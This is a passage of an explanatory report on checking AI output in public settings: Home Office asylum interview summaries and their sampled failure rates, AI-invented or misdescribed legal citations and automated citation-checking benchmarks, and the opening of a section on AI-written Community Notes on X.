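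The 0.3% figure and the 22% failure rate describe the same sample. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* bases both on 203 summaries. Open Rights Group's sources include two ministerial letters, one from Norris on 22 June and one from his successor, Anna Turley, on 7 August. But Illingworth traces the counts to a Home Office reply to a freedom of information request, and Norris's letter was too early to cover July.

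The 0.3% is a rough estimate because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Illingworth reached a similar figure using a total of about 70,000, an average of 17,515 cases a month multiplied by four. However, the tool was in use for only about three of those months. A total of 70,000 would also exceed the 62,171 cases waiting for an initial decision at the end of September 2025. The specialists therefore probably checked more than 0.3% of the summaries, but still a small share.

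Open Rights Group gives two failure rates for the 203 summaries. In the first review, 45 failed (22%) and 139 passed, which leaves 19 unexplained. If all 19 were faulty, the first rate would be 32%. Summaries that failed or raised a concern went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed, or 15% of the original 203.

All these rates depend on what the specialists count as a failure. According to the Home Office's description of its marking form, which Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if specialists consider it unhelpful for getting to know the case or give it 2 or less for factual consistency. They also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone can't fail a summary. A summary that omitted Mr Tesfaye's explanation could therefore pass if specialists found it otherwise accurate and useful. The 22% may exclude many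 of the omissions that matter most to claimants.

Asylum Policy Search gets even less checking. Norris told Parliament in April that specialists were still testing it, but Turley confirmed in August that the testing had stopped.

### What 45 failures in 203 can show

If the specialists picked the 203 summaries at random, the failure rate in the sample, *p*, is 45/203, or about 22%. The rate among all summaries could be somewhat higher or lower. For a sample of *n* items, statisticians measure this uncertainty with the standard error:

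√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.222 × 0.778 / 203) ≈ 0.029

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, which gives roughly 16% to 28%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples and low rates, gives 17% to 28%. If the Home Office drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many summaries the specialists check, and hardly at all on what share of the total that is. A random sample of 203 from 7,000 summaries is almost as precise as one from 70,000. Halving the margin of error would take about 800 checks. Checking only 0.3% of the summaries therefore does little to weaken the estimate, but it matters much more for the people whose summaries nobody checked. If the tool wrote 20,000 summaries and 22% were faulty, 4,400 would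 be faulty, and the specialists would have found 45 of them. Not all of the remaining faulty summaries would lead to a wrong decision, since some errors don't matter and a caseworker who reads the transcript can catch others.

The tool did not necessarily get worse after the pilot. If the pilot's 9% refers to about 334 summaries, its interval is about 6% to 12%, well below the first review's 17% to 28%. The second review's 15% has an interval of about 11% to 20%, which slightly overlaps the pilot's. More importantly, the pilot and the later marking measured different things. Specialists in the pilot removed summaries for missing information, while the later marking rules do not fail a summary on relevance alone.

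When a sample contains no errors, a different calculation gives an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose the Home Office wanted to show that fewer than 1% of summaries contain a serious mistake, such as a wrong date of arrest. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no such mistakes in *n* randomly chosen summaries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

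By this rule, specialists would need to check 300 summaries and find no serious mistakes to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of serious mistakes is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take 3,000 summaries. If they found just one serious mistake in 300, the rate could be as high as about 1.6%. A sample of 203 is too small for the 1% target because, even with no serious mistakes, the upper limit is about 1.5%. Among 20,000 claimants, that could mean about 300 people with a serious mistake in their summary.

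### What an overall rate hides

The calculations above assume a random sample, in which every summary has the same chance of selection. If specialists pick short transcripts or cases from one office, the interval can be badly wrong no matter how many summaries they check. Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office has refused to explain how it tests the tools for quality, so outsiders can't judge how well the 203 summaries represent the rest.

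A random sample can also miss a problem that affects a small group. Suppose the tool fails on 20% of interviews in most languages but on 60% in one language that accounts for 5% of interviews. The overall failure rate is 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 60% = 22%, the same as in the Home Office's sample. A random sample of 203 would contain only about ten interviews in that language. If two of those ten failed, the result would match the 20% rate in most other languages, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 51%.

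A stratified sample deals with this by drawing a set number of summaries from each group. If 60 of 100 summaries in the affected language failed, the confidence interval for the failure rate in that language would be about 50% to 69%, and the problem would be obvious. To estimate the overall rate, the auditor would weight each group's result by its share of all interviews. But the auditor has to choose the groups in advance, and splitting them by language, nationality and type of claim quickly leads to a lot of summaries to check.

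There are reasons to expect such differences. Many claimants speak through an interpreter, so the transcript may already be awkward or ambiguous. The legal opinion cites research in which language models were less accurate about cultures that English-language texts seldom describe. It also cites evidence that models can neglect the middle of a long text and struggle with ambiguity and implied meaning. The pilot found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but the Home Office said there were too few cases to test other characteristics fully.

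An overall error rate doesn't show how serious the errors are. A misspelled village name and a missing account of torture could each count as one failure, or not count at all. An auditor could record whether each error affects a fact that the decision depends on. The auditor could also sample extra summaries from refused cases, where an error is most likely to have harmed the claimant.

### Do caseworkers still read the transcript?

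The Home Office's main defence is that the tool does not make decisions. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence specific to a claimant before deciding, and that quality checks cover whether they have considered every document submitted in support of the claim. A caseworker who follows this rule will see Mr Tesfaye's explanation even if the summary leaves it out.

Critics say the summary can still shape what the caseworker notices. Open Rights Group points out that both tools write new text that can filter, reframe or omit relevant facts. The legal opinion also questions how caseworkers can save 23 minutes on reviewing the transcript if they still read all of it to check the summary.

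A caseworker who conducted the interview weeks earlier may need only a reminder, and caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. Knowing the outline of a case can also make a long transcript quicker to read. This could explain at least part of the time saved, so the saving doesn't prove that caseworkers skip pages. But it also doesn't support the claim that the tool leaves their reading unchanged.

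None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed after the pilot felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence that the summaries had no influence, because people often don't notice such influence, as with the physicians who trusted faulty AI drafts. The lawyers recommend technical measures that make caseworkers open the source material, and a log of each step. Asylum Policy Search already requires caseworkers to open the full country note. A log can record that someone opened a transcript for two minutes, but not whether they understood it.

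Working conditions make caseworkers more likely to rely on summaries. Electronic Immigration Network describes an inspection by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, which found that managers compressed training, focused on productivity and provided limited quality assurance. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 decision-makers left, an annual rate of 42.2%, typically after about 11 months in the job. Caseworkers with targets to meet have more reason to trust a clear summary, and inexperience makes it harder for them to notice what is missing.

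Routine checks may not reveal errors in the AI summaries. According to Illingworth, the mandatory monthly check covers whether caseworkers considered the evidence, but not the AI summary. Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. That is very few given the failure rate in the sample. Caseworkers may have missed the errors, thought them unimportant, or simply not reported them.

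Open Rights Group also questions whether the tools have made the system faster. Since April 2026, the monthly average of initial decisions has been about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision has risen by 29%. The tools may not have caused these changes, because staffing and the mix of cases also affect both figures. But there is no clear sign that saving 23 minutes on one task has shortened the wait for claimants.

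As an alternative, the lawyers suggest an index that would list, for example, the paragraphs in which the claimant describes torture, instead of retelling them. An index can still miss a passage, but it can't change the date of an arrest, and it directs the caseworker to the claimant's own words. A summary with references would have some of the same benefit, as source passages did for lay reviewers. References would help a caseworker find Mr Tesfaye's date of arrest, but not the explanation that the summary omitted.

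### What the claimant can correct

Mr Tesfaye would spot either error immediately, since he knows when police arrested him and what he told the interviewer. Illingworth explains that claimants can correct the record of their interview but can't see the AI summary of it. Turley wrote in August that the Home Office does not specifically tell claimants that it has used AI in considering their claims.

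In a freedom of information reply quoted in the legal opinion, the Home Office says the summary is an additional aid and doesn't replace the caseworker's duty to review the full transcript. In *Asylum*, another written answer to Parliament, the Home Office says that it gives claimants no details of its processes or tools, and that the introduction of AI has not changed this. On this view, the summary is like a caseworker's private notes, which claimants also don't correct.

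The comparison is only partly convincing. A caseworker who writes notes has to read or listen to the interview first, but can read an AI summary without doing either. Reading the summary first may also affect how they interpret the transcript.

The Home Office could send the summary to the claimant or their lawyer and allow a few days for corrections before deciding the claim. This would add a delay, and many claimants would need a translation. Some might also use the opportunity to improve their account, so the caseworker would have to check any correction against the transcript. But that is quicker than checking the whole summary, because the claimant would point to the disputed passage. Review by the claimant or their lawyer is also one of the few checks that could reliably catch omissions.

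At present, claimants may discover an error in an AI summary only if it appears in the reasons for refusal. They might notice a wrong date there, but the effect of an explanation that the summary left out could be hard to detect. A refused claimant can appeal to an independent tribunal and correct a mistake there, but only after a wrong refusal has begun to cause harm.

That safeguard may change under the Immigration and Asylum Bill. In observations dated August 2026 and published by Electronic Immigration Network, the United Nations refugee agency, UNHCR, raises concerns about clauses that would treat appellants' credibility as damaged if they miss deadlines, and about adjudicators who may not be legally qualified. It recommends that late evidence should not automatically count against an appellant. These comments would matter to someone who learned late in an appeal that an AI summary had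 misreported their interview, although they are not about AI.

### The legal arguments

In the March 2026 legal opinion, the lawyers object to how the Home Office tested the tools, what safeguards it provides and what it tells claimants. They do not conclude that using AI in asylum work is unlawful in itself. They accept that caseworkers may use summaries as an aid if they also consider all the source material properly. On the information the lawyers had, caseworkers did not appear to be handing their decisions over to the software.

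Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids states to send people to a country where they face a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment. It also requires a rigorous assessment of that risk. The lawyers think an assessment is unlikely to be rigorous enough if inaccurate summaries can influence it and adequate safeguards, including a robust appeals process, are missing.

Under English public law, a department must make reasonable enquiries before adopting a tool (the *Tameside* duty). The lawyers consider this duty stricter here because a wrong decision can put someone in danger. They think the Home Office should have measured the tools' accuracy, effect on decisions and risk of bias, and considered alternatives. A court might also overturn an individual refusal if the caseworker missed relevant evidence because a summary left it out, or relied on an important fact that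 was wrong.

The lawyers' firmest conclusion is that, as a matter of fairness, claimants have a right to know that the Home Office is using AI in their case and to receive the output. They argue that the failure to tell claimants is "likely to be unlawful". Data protection law supports a similar argument, because it gives people the right to see their personal data, to have it kept accurate and to have errors corrected. An exemption applies where using those rights would be likely to harm immigration control, but the lawyers could not foresee how that would happen here.

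The lawyers were more cautious about equality law, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect groups such as ethnic minorities or disabled people. The Home Office says its assessments show that it met this duty. Because it had not published them, the lawyers said they could not be satisfied that it had met the duty.

The lawyers thought it unlikely that departments have a direct legal duty to follow the whole of the government's AI Playbook, although a court might use it to judge what is reasonable or fair. Open Rights Group overstates this part of the opinion when it reports that the lawyers found the failure to follow the Playbook likely to be unlawful. According to Open Rights Group's *Digital Privacy*, the Home Office has since confirmed that it did not follow the Playbook's principles.

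The opinion is advice to a campaigning organisation, not a court ruling, and the lawyers wrote it before the summarisation tool was in general use. They complained that they could find no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the source material. Norris's statement in April answers that complaint at least in part, but does not provide the logs or technical safeguards they wanted. They also described the pilot's quality check as a comparison of outcomes, whereas the Home Office compared how often reviewers upheld the decisions. That is better evidence, but it still doesn't show whether the summaries included the facts that mattered. (The European Union's AI Act generally classes tools that help officials examine asylum claims as high-risk, but it doesn't bind the Home Office.)

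### Who checks the Home Office

Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, commission an independent audit and ask the borders inspectorate to investigate. The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit. Its reason, quoted by Illingworth, is that the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". The results may therefore change, but early deployment is also when an audit could prevent the most harm.

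The inspectorate has not confirmed whether it will investigate the tools. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the inspectorate told WIRED in late October that it was aware of concerns about them, but could not confirm which subjects it was considering until it published its annual priorities. It also referred to its 2025 finding that one tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied". A campaigner at Open Rights Group told WIRED that the inspectorate had asked the organisation for more information.

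The data regulator, the Information Commission, is investigating the Home Office's refusal to tell Open Rights Group how staff use the tools and what training they received. The investigation could reveal more about caseworkers' reliance on summaries, but it concerns disclosure, not the accuracy of the summaries or decisions.

In a separate case in July 2026, a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused a claim by a Moroccan woman and her child. WIRED did not establish whether either asylum tool had produced the document, but an audit should look for this kind of harm.

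The model behind the tools may also change soon. OpenAI told WIRED that it would retire GPT-4 in January 2027. It isn't clear whether this affects the tools, because WIRED says both are built on GPT-4, while Open Rights Group identifies the model as GPT-4o. If the Home Office switches to a newer model, the summaries may well improve. It would need to check a new sample to find out, because the 203 checks were of summaries from the old model.

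## Invented and misdescribed legal citations in court filings

An asylum claimant in Britain can't see the AI summary of their interview, but the parties to a lawsuit receive each other's written arguments and have good reason to look for mistakes in them. The arguments cite earlier court decisions to show what the law is, and anyone with access to those decisions can check the citations. Language models sometimes invent decisions or misdescribe real ones. Lawyers, people representing themselves and a few judges have repeated these errors.

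In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Appeals courts now quote the judge's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), a guide from the non-profit that runs the free case database CourtListener.

### What the case count shows

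Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, collects such decisions in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 cases on 23 November.

Charlotin includes a decision if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI, and discussed this in more than a passing remark. He also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved. He leaves out accusations that no court took up, and he doesn't try to track every fake citation. An entry may record only a warning, so the total of 2,334 is not a count of people punished by courts.

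The United States accounted for 1,492 of the entries in October, partly because its court records are easier to search. Vaquill counted 885 American entries involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) reports that a separate British list reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October.

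None of these figures is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text or how many errors went unnoticed. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. That may be true of invented cases, which someone usually notices eventually, but the database is a poor guide to subtler errors. Of the 50 most recent entries in a copy from early May 2026, 42 involved invented material. Fifteen involved a misrepresented source, and only one of those had no other problem. Misrepresentation alone may be rare, or courts may seldom notice it unless an invented case has already made them suspicious.

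The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, but some of it is only a delay in finding cases. The total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but the fourth quarter had just 117 cases, so at least 33 of the additions were older. The figures for recent quarters will probably grow as more decisions are found, and it's too early to say how much of the decline will remain.

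*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) suggests that newer models don't necessarily produce fewer false citations. The Princeton University researchers gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT that had each been the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They counted a citation as false if the case didn't exist or had the wrong name. The rate fell from about 25% for the early versions to 1.23% for the best version of mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. The experiment ended before the decline in Charlotin's figures began, so both findings could be right.

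### Five ways to get a citation wrong

An American case citation contains several claims. In *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), the names identify the parties. The decision begins on page 762 of volume 997 of F.2d, a series of law reports, and the passage that supports the writer's point is on page 767. The parentheses give the court and the year. The sentence before the citation usually adds a claim about what the court decided.

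Liu and colleagues sorted the errors they found in real filings into five types:

| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | A plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which doesn't exist | Look up the citation |
| Wrong case name | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited a case called *Tinch* with a reference number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Look up the citation |
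| Wrong page | A brief points to page 511 when the passage is on page 514 | Read the page in a copy with official page numbers |
| Misquotation | A plaintiff in Colorado quoted words that do not appear in *Chambers v. NASCO* | Search the text of the opinion |
| Misrepresentation | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about defamation that the opinion doesn't discuss | Read the opinion |

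A non-existent case is an invention, a wrong name or page is a misattribution, and a misquotation is a distortion. A misrepresented case is a distortion if the writer changed the rule, or a misattribution if the rule is real but comes from another decision.

Omissions, which are not among the five, also cause harm. A brief can cite a real case accurately but fail to mention that a higher court has since overturned it. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or conceded points for no reason. Citation-checking services called citators can flag an overturned case, but only a lawyer who knows the client's case is likely to notice that a good argument is missing.

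Misrepresentation is probably the most dangerous of the five. An invented case could do just as much damage if a judge relied on it, but a clerk can catch it in seconds by looking it up. A misrepresented case passes that check because the decision is real and its name and date are correct, which may give the clerk more confidence in the false claim. To find the error, someone has to read the opinion, which may be long, and understand how its reasoning applies. If nobody does, the judge may apply a rule that doesn't exist, and later courts may follow that ruling.

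Not every misrepresentation is serious. A wrong page number mostly wastes time, while a misquotation can range from a harmless change of wording to a missing "not" that reverses the meaning. Lawyers also exaggerated what precedents supported long before they had chatbots. The opposing lawyer has a reason to read the cited cases, but an opponent without a lawyer may not know how.

### Planting errors in old briefs

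Liu and colleagues then built LePhantomCite, a test of whether software can find such errors. It contains 1,300 short texts, of which 1,000 are excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were in common use. The researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 texts are AI-written statements of what a case decided. The team checked these by hand and found 42 correct. Of the 4,499 citations in the test, 1,107 are faulty.

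The main system tested gave a model up to 30 steps for each excerpt. At each step, it could look up a citation, search CourtListener or the web, or read an opinion. It also kept a running list of what it had confirmed and what was still open. The first results, in a draft from May 2026 and a blog post, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave GPT-5 a recall of 82.8%. The revised paper replaces these figures and adds a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's own coding software:

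| | GPT-5, May draft | GPT-5, revised | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent cases found | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case names found | 97.1% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Misquotations found | 82.6% | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresentations found | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong pages found | 18.2% | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| All errors found (recall) | 82.8% | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Flags that were right (precision) | 47.6% | 40.8% | 76.1% |

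GPT-5 found more errors than Opus 4.8, but most of its flags were false alarms. Without search tools, GPT-5's recall fell to 58.2%. Opus 4.8 raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors. The two models ran in different software, so the results don't show which is better at legal work.

The low scores for wrong pages are largely due to missing data. Official page numbers come from commercial publishers, and many free copies of opinions lack them. In one excerpt, GPT-5 confirmed that two quoted phrases came from *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, but it couldn't confirm the page because the copy it had found contained no page markers. Liu and colleagues wrote in their May draft that free databases do not include official page numbers at all. In the revised paper, they wrote only that some copies lack them, and reported that 19.9% of the opinions the models retrieved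 had no page numbers or no usable text. A more capable model would still have this problem unless it had access to a commercial database.

Some of the other scores are probably too high. The researchers made sure the planted non-existent cases were false by citing law reports that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", but a chatbot's invented citations usually look more plausible. The planted misquotations replace a word or two with synonyms, which makes them hard to spot but mostly harmless, so the test provides little evidence about quotations that reverse a court's meaning. About 258 of the 416 misrepresentations are simple statements of a case's main decision, and a claim about one paragraph in a long opinion may well be harder to check.

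Real briefs are also much longer than the excerpts. The typical excerpt contained two citations, while the longest brief in the collection had more than 1,000. Even on excerpts, GPT-5 often ran out of steps, which accounted for 36.7% of the missed errors the team reviewed. It sometimes repeated a failed search instead of concluding that the case did not exist. Both models are older than the best now available, and a newer model may waste fewer steps.

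The system also found more than ten mistakes that nobody had planted. One brief cited page 659 of volume 216 when the case was in volume 276. The lawyers who wrote and checked these briefs had worked without AI and missed the errors.

### Eight real errors among 58 flags

A quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are faulty. If errors are rarer in real filings, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms. Suppose a court receives 1,000 citations, of which 1% misrepresent the case they cite. A checker with a recall of 84% flags about eight of those ten. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 sound citations, it adds about 50 false alarms:

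0.84 × 10 ≈ 8 real errors
0.05 × 990 ≈ 50 false alarms

Only eight of the 58 flags are right, or about one in seven.

The 5% is an assumption. Liu and colleagues report false-alarm rates only for 132 real citations that a CourtListener lookup couldn't find, of which GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25.0% and Opus 4.8 flagged 10.9%. But a rough overall rate follows from their other results. For each planted error, a checker raises this many false alarms:

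recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For GPT-5, that is 0.844 × 0.592 / 0.408, or about 1.2. The collection has about three sound citations for every faulty one, so GPT-5 raised roughly 40 false alarms per 100 sound citations. The same calculation gives about six per 100 for Opus 4.8. These are estimates for the whole collection, and one citation can attract several flags because the checker may object to its page, its quotation and its description separately. With these rates, the example changes a good deal:

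| Checker | Misrepresentations flagged, out of 10 | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed 5% false-alarm rate | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| Opus 4.8 (estimate) | 7 | 59 | 10% |
| GPT-5 (estimate) | 8 | 396 | 2% |

The first checker could still be useful. If a clerk needs ten minutes to read the relevant part of an opinion, checking 58 flags takes about ten hours, while checking all 1,000 citations takes about 167. At GPT-5's rate, the clerk would need about 67 hours to find the same eight errors. But a clerk who has just dismissed six false alarms may wrongly dismiss the seventh flag too.

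The result also depends heavily on how common errors are. If 5% of the citations were misrepresented, the first checker would flag 42 real errors and about 48 sound citations, so nearly half its flags would be correct. A court could therefore get more from the same software by using it where errors are likely. An invented case elsewhere in the filing is one sign of this. In the May copy of Charlotin's database, 13 of the 15 recent entries with a misrepresented source also had invented material. Part of that overlap may arise because judges read more closely once they have found a fake, but a filing with one invented case still seems a sensible place to start reading.

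Simple lookups raise false alarms as well. When the Princeton researchers collected old briefs for the test, they extracted 27,949 different citations and could not find 2,854 of them on CourtListener. Most of the missing citations used reference numbers from the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis. A program that treated every missing citation as fake would have wrongly flagged about a tenth of the total. Weaker models often made this mistake. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of the 132 real citations that the lookup missed. GPT-5 sometimes did better by searching elsewhere. It confirmed one unpublished decision, *Walters v. Benedict College*, by finding another court document that quoted it.

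### How human checks fail

The person who files a document should check it first. If they don't, the other side, the judge's clerks and finally the judge have to catch any errors. Errors have got past all of them, often for the same reasons people miss mistakes in any fluent draft. Lawyers who missed errors have also told courts they were short of time.

Finding errors in a draft does not help if the wrong version is filed. In *JMOR Properties v. Artist Alley Townhomes*, the lawyer said that a corrected draft existed but that the uncorrected one had gone to the court. If so, someone had found the errors, but the versions were mixed up. A firm can guard against this only by checking the final file after the last edit, when it has the least time.

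In *United States v. Farris*, which a federal appeals court decided in April 2026, the brief cited real cases but misused them, so looking up each citation would not have exposed the problem. According to Vaquill, the lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the company behind Westlaw, and the court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites *Farris* alongside a 2025 study in which legal research tools that search for sources before answering gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools have probably improved since, but lawyers may read their answers less sceptically than a chatbot's because the tools come from trusted publishers.

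Corrections can fail too. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a court filing that contained nonexistent quotations. The lawyer submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate description of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and more than 200 trained employees. Similarly, the judge in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* found that lawyers had deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported. In June 2026, Masnick of the technology site Techdirt reported on lawyers whose corrected brief contained more fake cases.

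In the first two cases, the lawyers removed the visible sign of an error without checking whether the argument still had any support. A better correction would be to return to the claim and either find a decision that supports it or withdraw it.

These errors can also reach a judge's order. In *Payne v. State*, decided in May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia cancelled a trial court's order and sent the case back. Charlotin's entry lists two invented and two misrepresented cases, and names both the prosecutor and the judge as users of AI. American judges often sign orders that one side has drafted. The judge is then the last person to review the text, which the other side may not have seen in its final form, and any invented case in it gains the authority of the court.

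The Georgia order could be appealed to a higher court, and in April 2026 a court annulled an arbitrator's award in Québec that relied on five non-existent sources. But many people can't afford an appeal, and those who trust the judge's citations may never learn that they had grounds for one.

### Penalties, promises and copies

Courts have mostly responded with sanctions, the penalties a judge can impose for misconduct. Vaquill found a dollar figure for 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. The largest, in *Couvrette*, was $110,204, although such totals can include the other side's legal fees. In 116 of the 587 entries, the lawyer also faced a professional sanction such as a suspension. People who represent themselves often get only a warning.

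Sanctions give lawyers a reason to check their citations and can encourage honesty after a mistake. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, an appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming. Another court said much the same when it suspended two lawyers for six months in *Lnu v. Blanche*. But a sanction comes after the court and the other side have spent time on the error. It also can't deter people who don't know that chatbots invent cases, and courts have found that many self-represented people don't know this.

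A certification rule makes filers promise that they have checked their citations. Florida's 2026 rule, as UNC Law Library quotes it, requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". This covers invented cases and clearly covers wrong names and page numbers, but a lawyer could argue that a case is "accurately cited" even when it doesn't support the point. A rule aimed at that last error, the most dangerous one, would have filers confirm that they have read the cited passage and that it supports the sentence citing it.

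Lawyers already have a duty to check what they sign, so a certificate mainly reminds them of it. It may do more for people without a lawyer, who might not have known about the duty. But anyone can sign a certificate without checking the filing, just as a police officer can sign an AI-drafted report without checking it. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certification rule for all its cases and decided against it.

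Some judges impose the requirement only on people who have already made a mistake. In *Parker v. Labat*, according to Charlotin, a federal judge in Georgia told a lawyer to attach a sworn statement to every later filing, confirming that he had personally checked each citation and quotation. This approach puts the burden on people who are more likely to make errors, but it doesn't prevent their first error.

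A rule that requires filers to attach copies of their sources is harder to satisfy without checking them than a rule that requires only a signature. In *Thornton v. Flathead County*, a judge in Montana ordered a self-represented plaintiff to file a paper copy of every authority he cited. Someone who tries to print an invented case will usually discover that it doesn't exist. Copies also save the clerk a search, and they make misrepresentation easier to spot if the filer marks the passage they rely on. Source passages similarly helped the lay reviewers who checked AI answers about threatened animals. A marked passage can still mislead if the next page limits it, so the clerk needs the whole opinion. The copy should also come from a court or a recognised database, since a chatbot can write a fake opinion as easily as a fake citation.

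However, the federal courts' record system charges by the page for copies, and Liu and colleagues report that commercial databases can charge up to $100 per search. They argue for free public access to all opinions, with official page numbers. Canada comes closer to this through CanLII, a free database of decisions from across the country. A Canadian tribunal could reasonably say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII", although CanLII doesn't allow automated checkers.

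### Screening at the courthouse

In their blog post, Liu and colleagues also suggest that courts could screen documents with software when people file them, or shortly before. Unlike the other responses, this wouldn't rely on filers to do the checking. It would treat every filing alike and could warn someone before a judge reads the error. Liu and colleagues point to a project by Stanford and Los Angeles County that uses AI to look for defects in requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant doesn't respond. Screening suits such cases because there may be no opponent to check the citations.

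How a court handles a flagged citation matters as much as the software that flags it. If a court automatically rejected every filing with a citation missing from CourtListener, it would turn away many sound filings, since about a tenth of the real citations in the old briefs were missing from that database. A clerk with access to a commercial database could clear most of those citations in a minute or two each. The court could also ask the filer for a copy of any flagged case, which would combine screening with the Montana judge's approach and limit the cost of copies to the doubtful citations. A filer who can't afford Westlaw would still need help to clear a false alarm.

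Screening for misrepresentation is further off. A flag would give a clerk a reason to read the opinion, but at the false-alarm rates estimated above, it would be weak evidence against the filer. Clerks would also need to keep checking some unflagged citations, because even the better checker misses one or two misrepresented cases in the example of 1,000 citations.

### Whether any of this reduces errors

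There is little evidence that any of these measures reduces errors. Sanctions have the longest record, but the number of cases kept climbing after *Mata*. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports an estimated 712 decisions by December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Judges have explained larger penalties by writing that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". This doesn't prove that sanctions fail, because AI use was growing quickly and there might have been even more cases without them.

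The apparent decline in 2026 is just as hard to interpret. Courts raised penalties and some adopted new rules while the models were improving. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to the technology, but his database cannot easily separate these effects. A court that starts checking more carefully will find more errors, so a successful screening programme could at first increase the number recorded.

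A random sample of filings would give better evidence. An auditor could compare courts that adopt a rule with similar courts that don't, before and after the change, which would help to separate the rule's effect from improvements in the models. If 2% of filings contained an invented case and a rule cut that to 1%, the auditor would need about 2,300 filings from before the change and another 2,300 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Including the comparison courts would at least double that number. Software could do most of the lookups, and a person could check any citations it couldn't find. But to learn whether the rule also reduced misrepresentation, someone would have to read the cited opinions, including those the software had confirmed exist.

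## AI-written Community Notes on X, rated by volunteers

The other side in a lawsuit has good reason to look for false citations, but a false post on social media often has no such opponent, so X, formerly Twitter, relies on its users to correct it. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short corrections that link to a source, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a correction under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

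The programme began as a pilot in January 2021. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025, and a year later AI accounts were writing more than half of the notes that the public sees. The raters are the only people who check most of these notes before they appear.

### From a post to a visible note

Suppose a post says that a county's polling stations close at 6 p.m., when they close at 8. Users can request a note or ask X's chatbot, Grok, whether the post is true. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the programme at X, write in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that both actions help to put the post on a list for AI writers.

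An AI account picks up the post, searches for evidence and drafts a note with the right closing time and a link to the county's website. Raters see a notice in purple text that AI wrote it. They mark the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons such as "good sources" or "note not needed".

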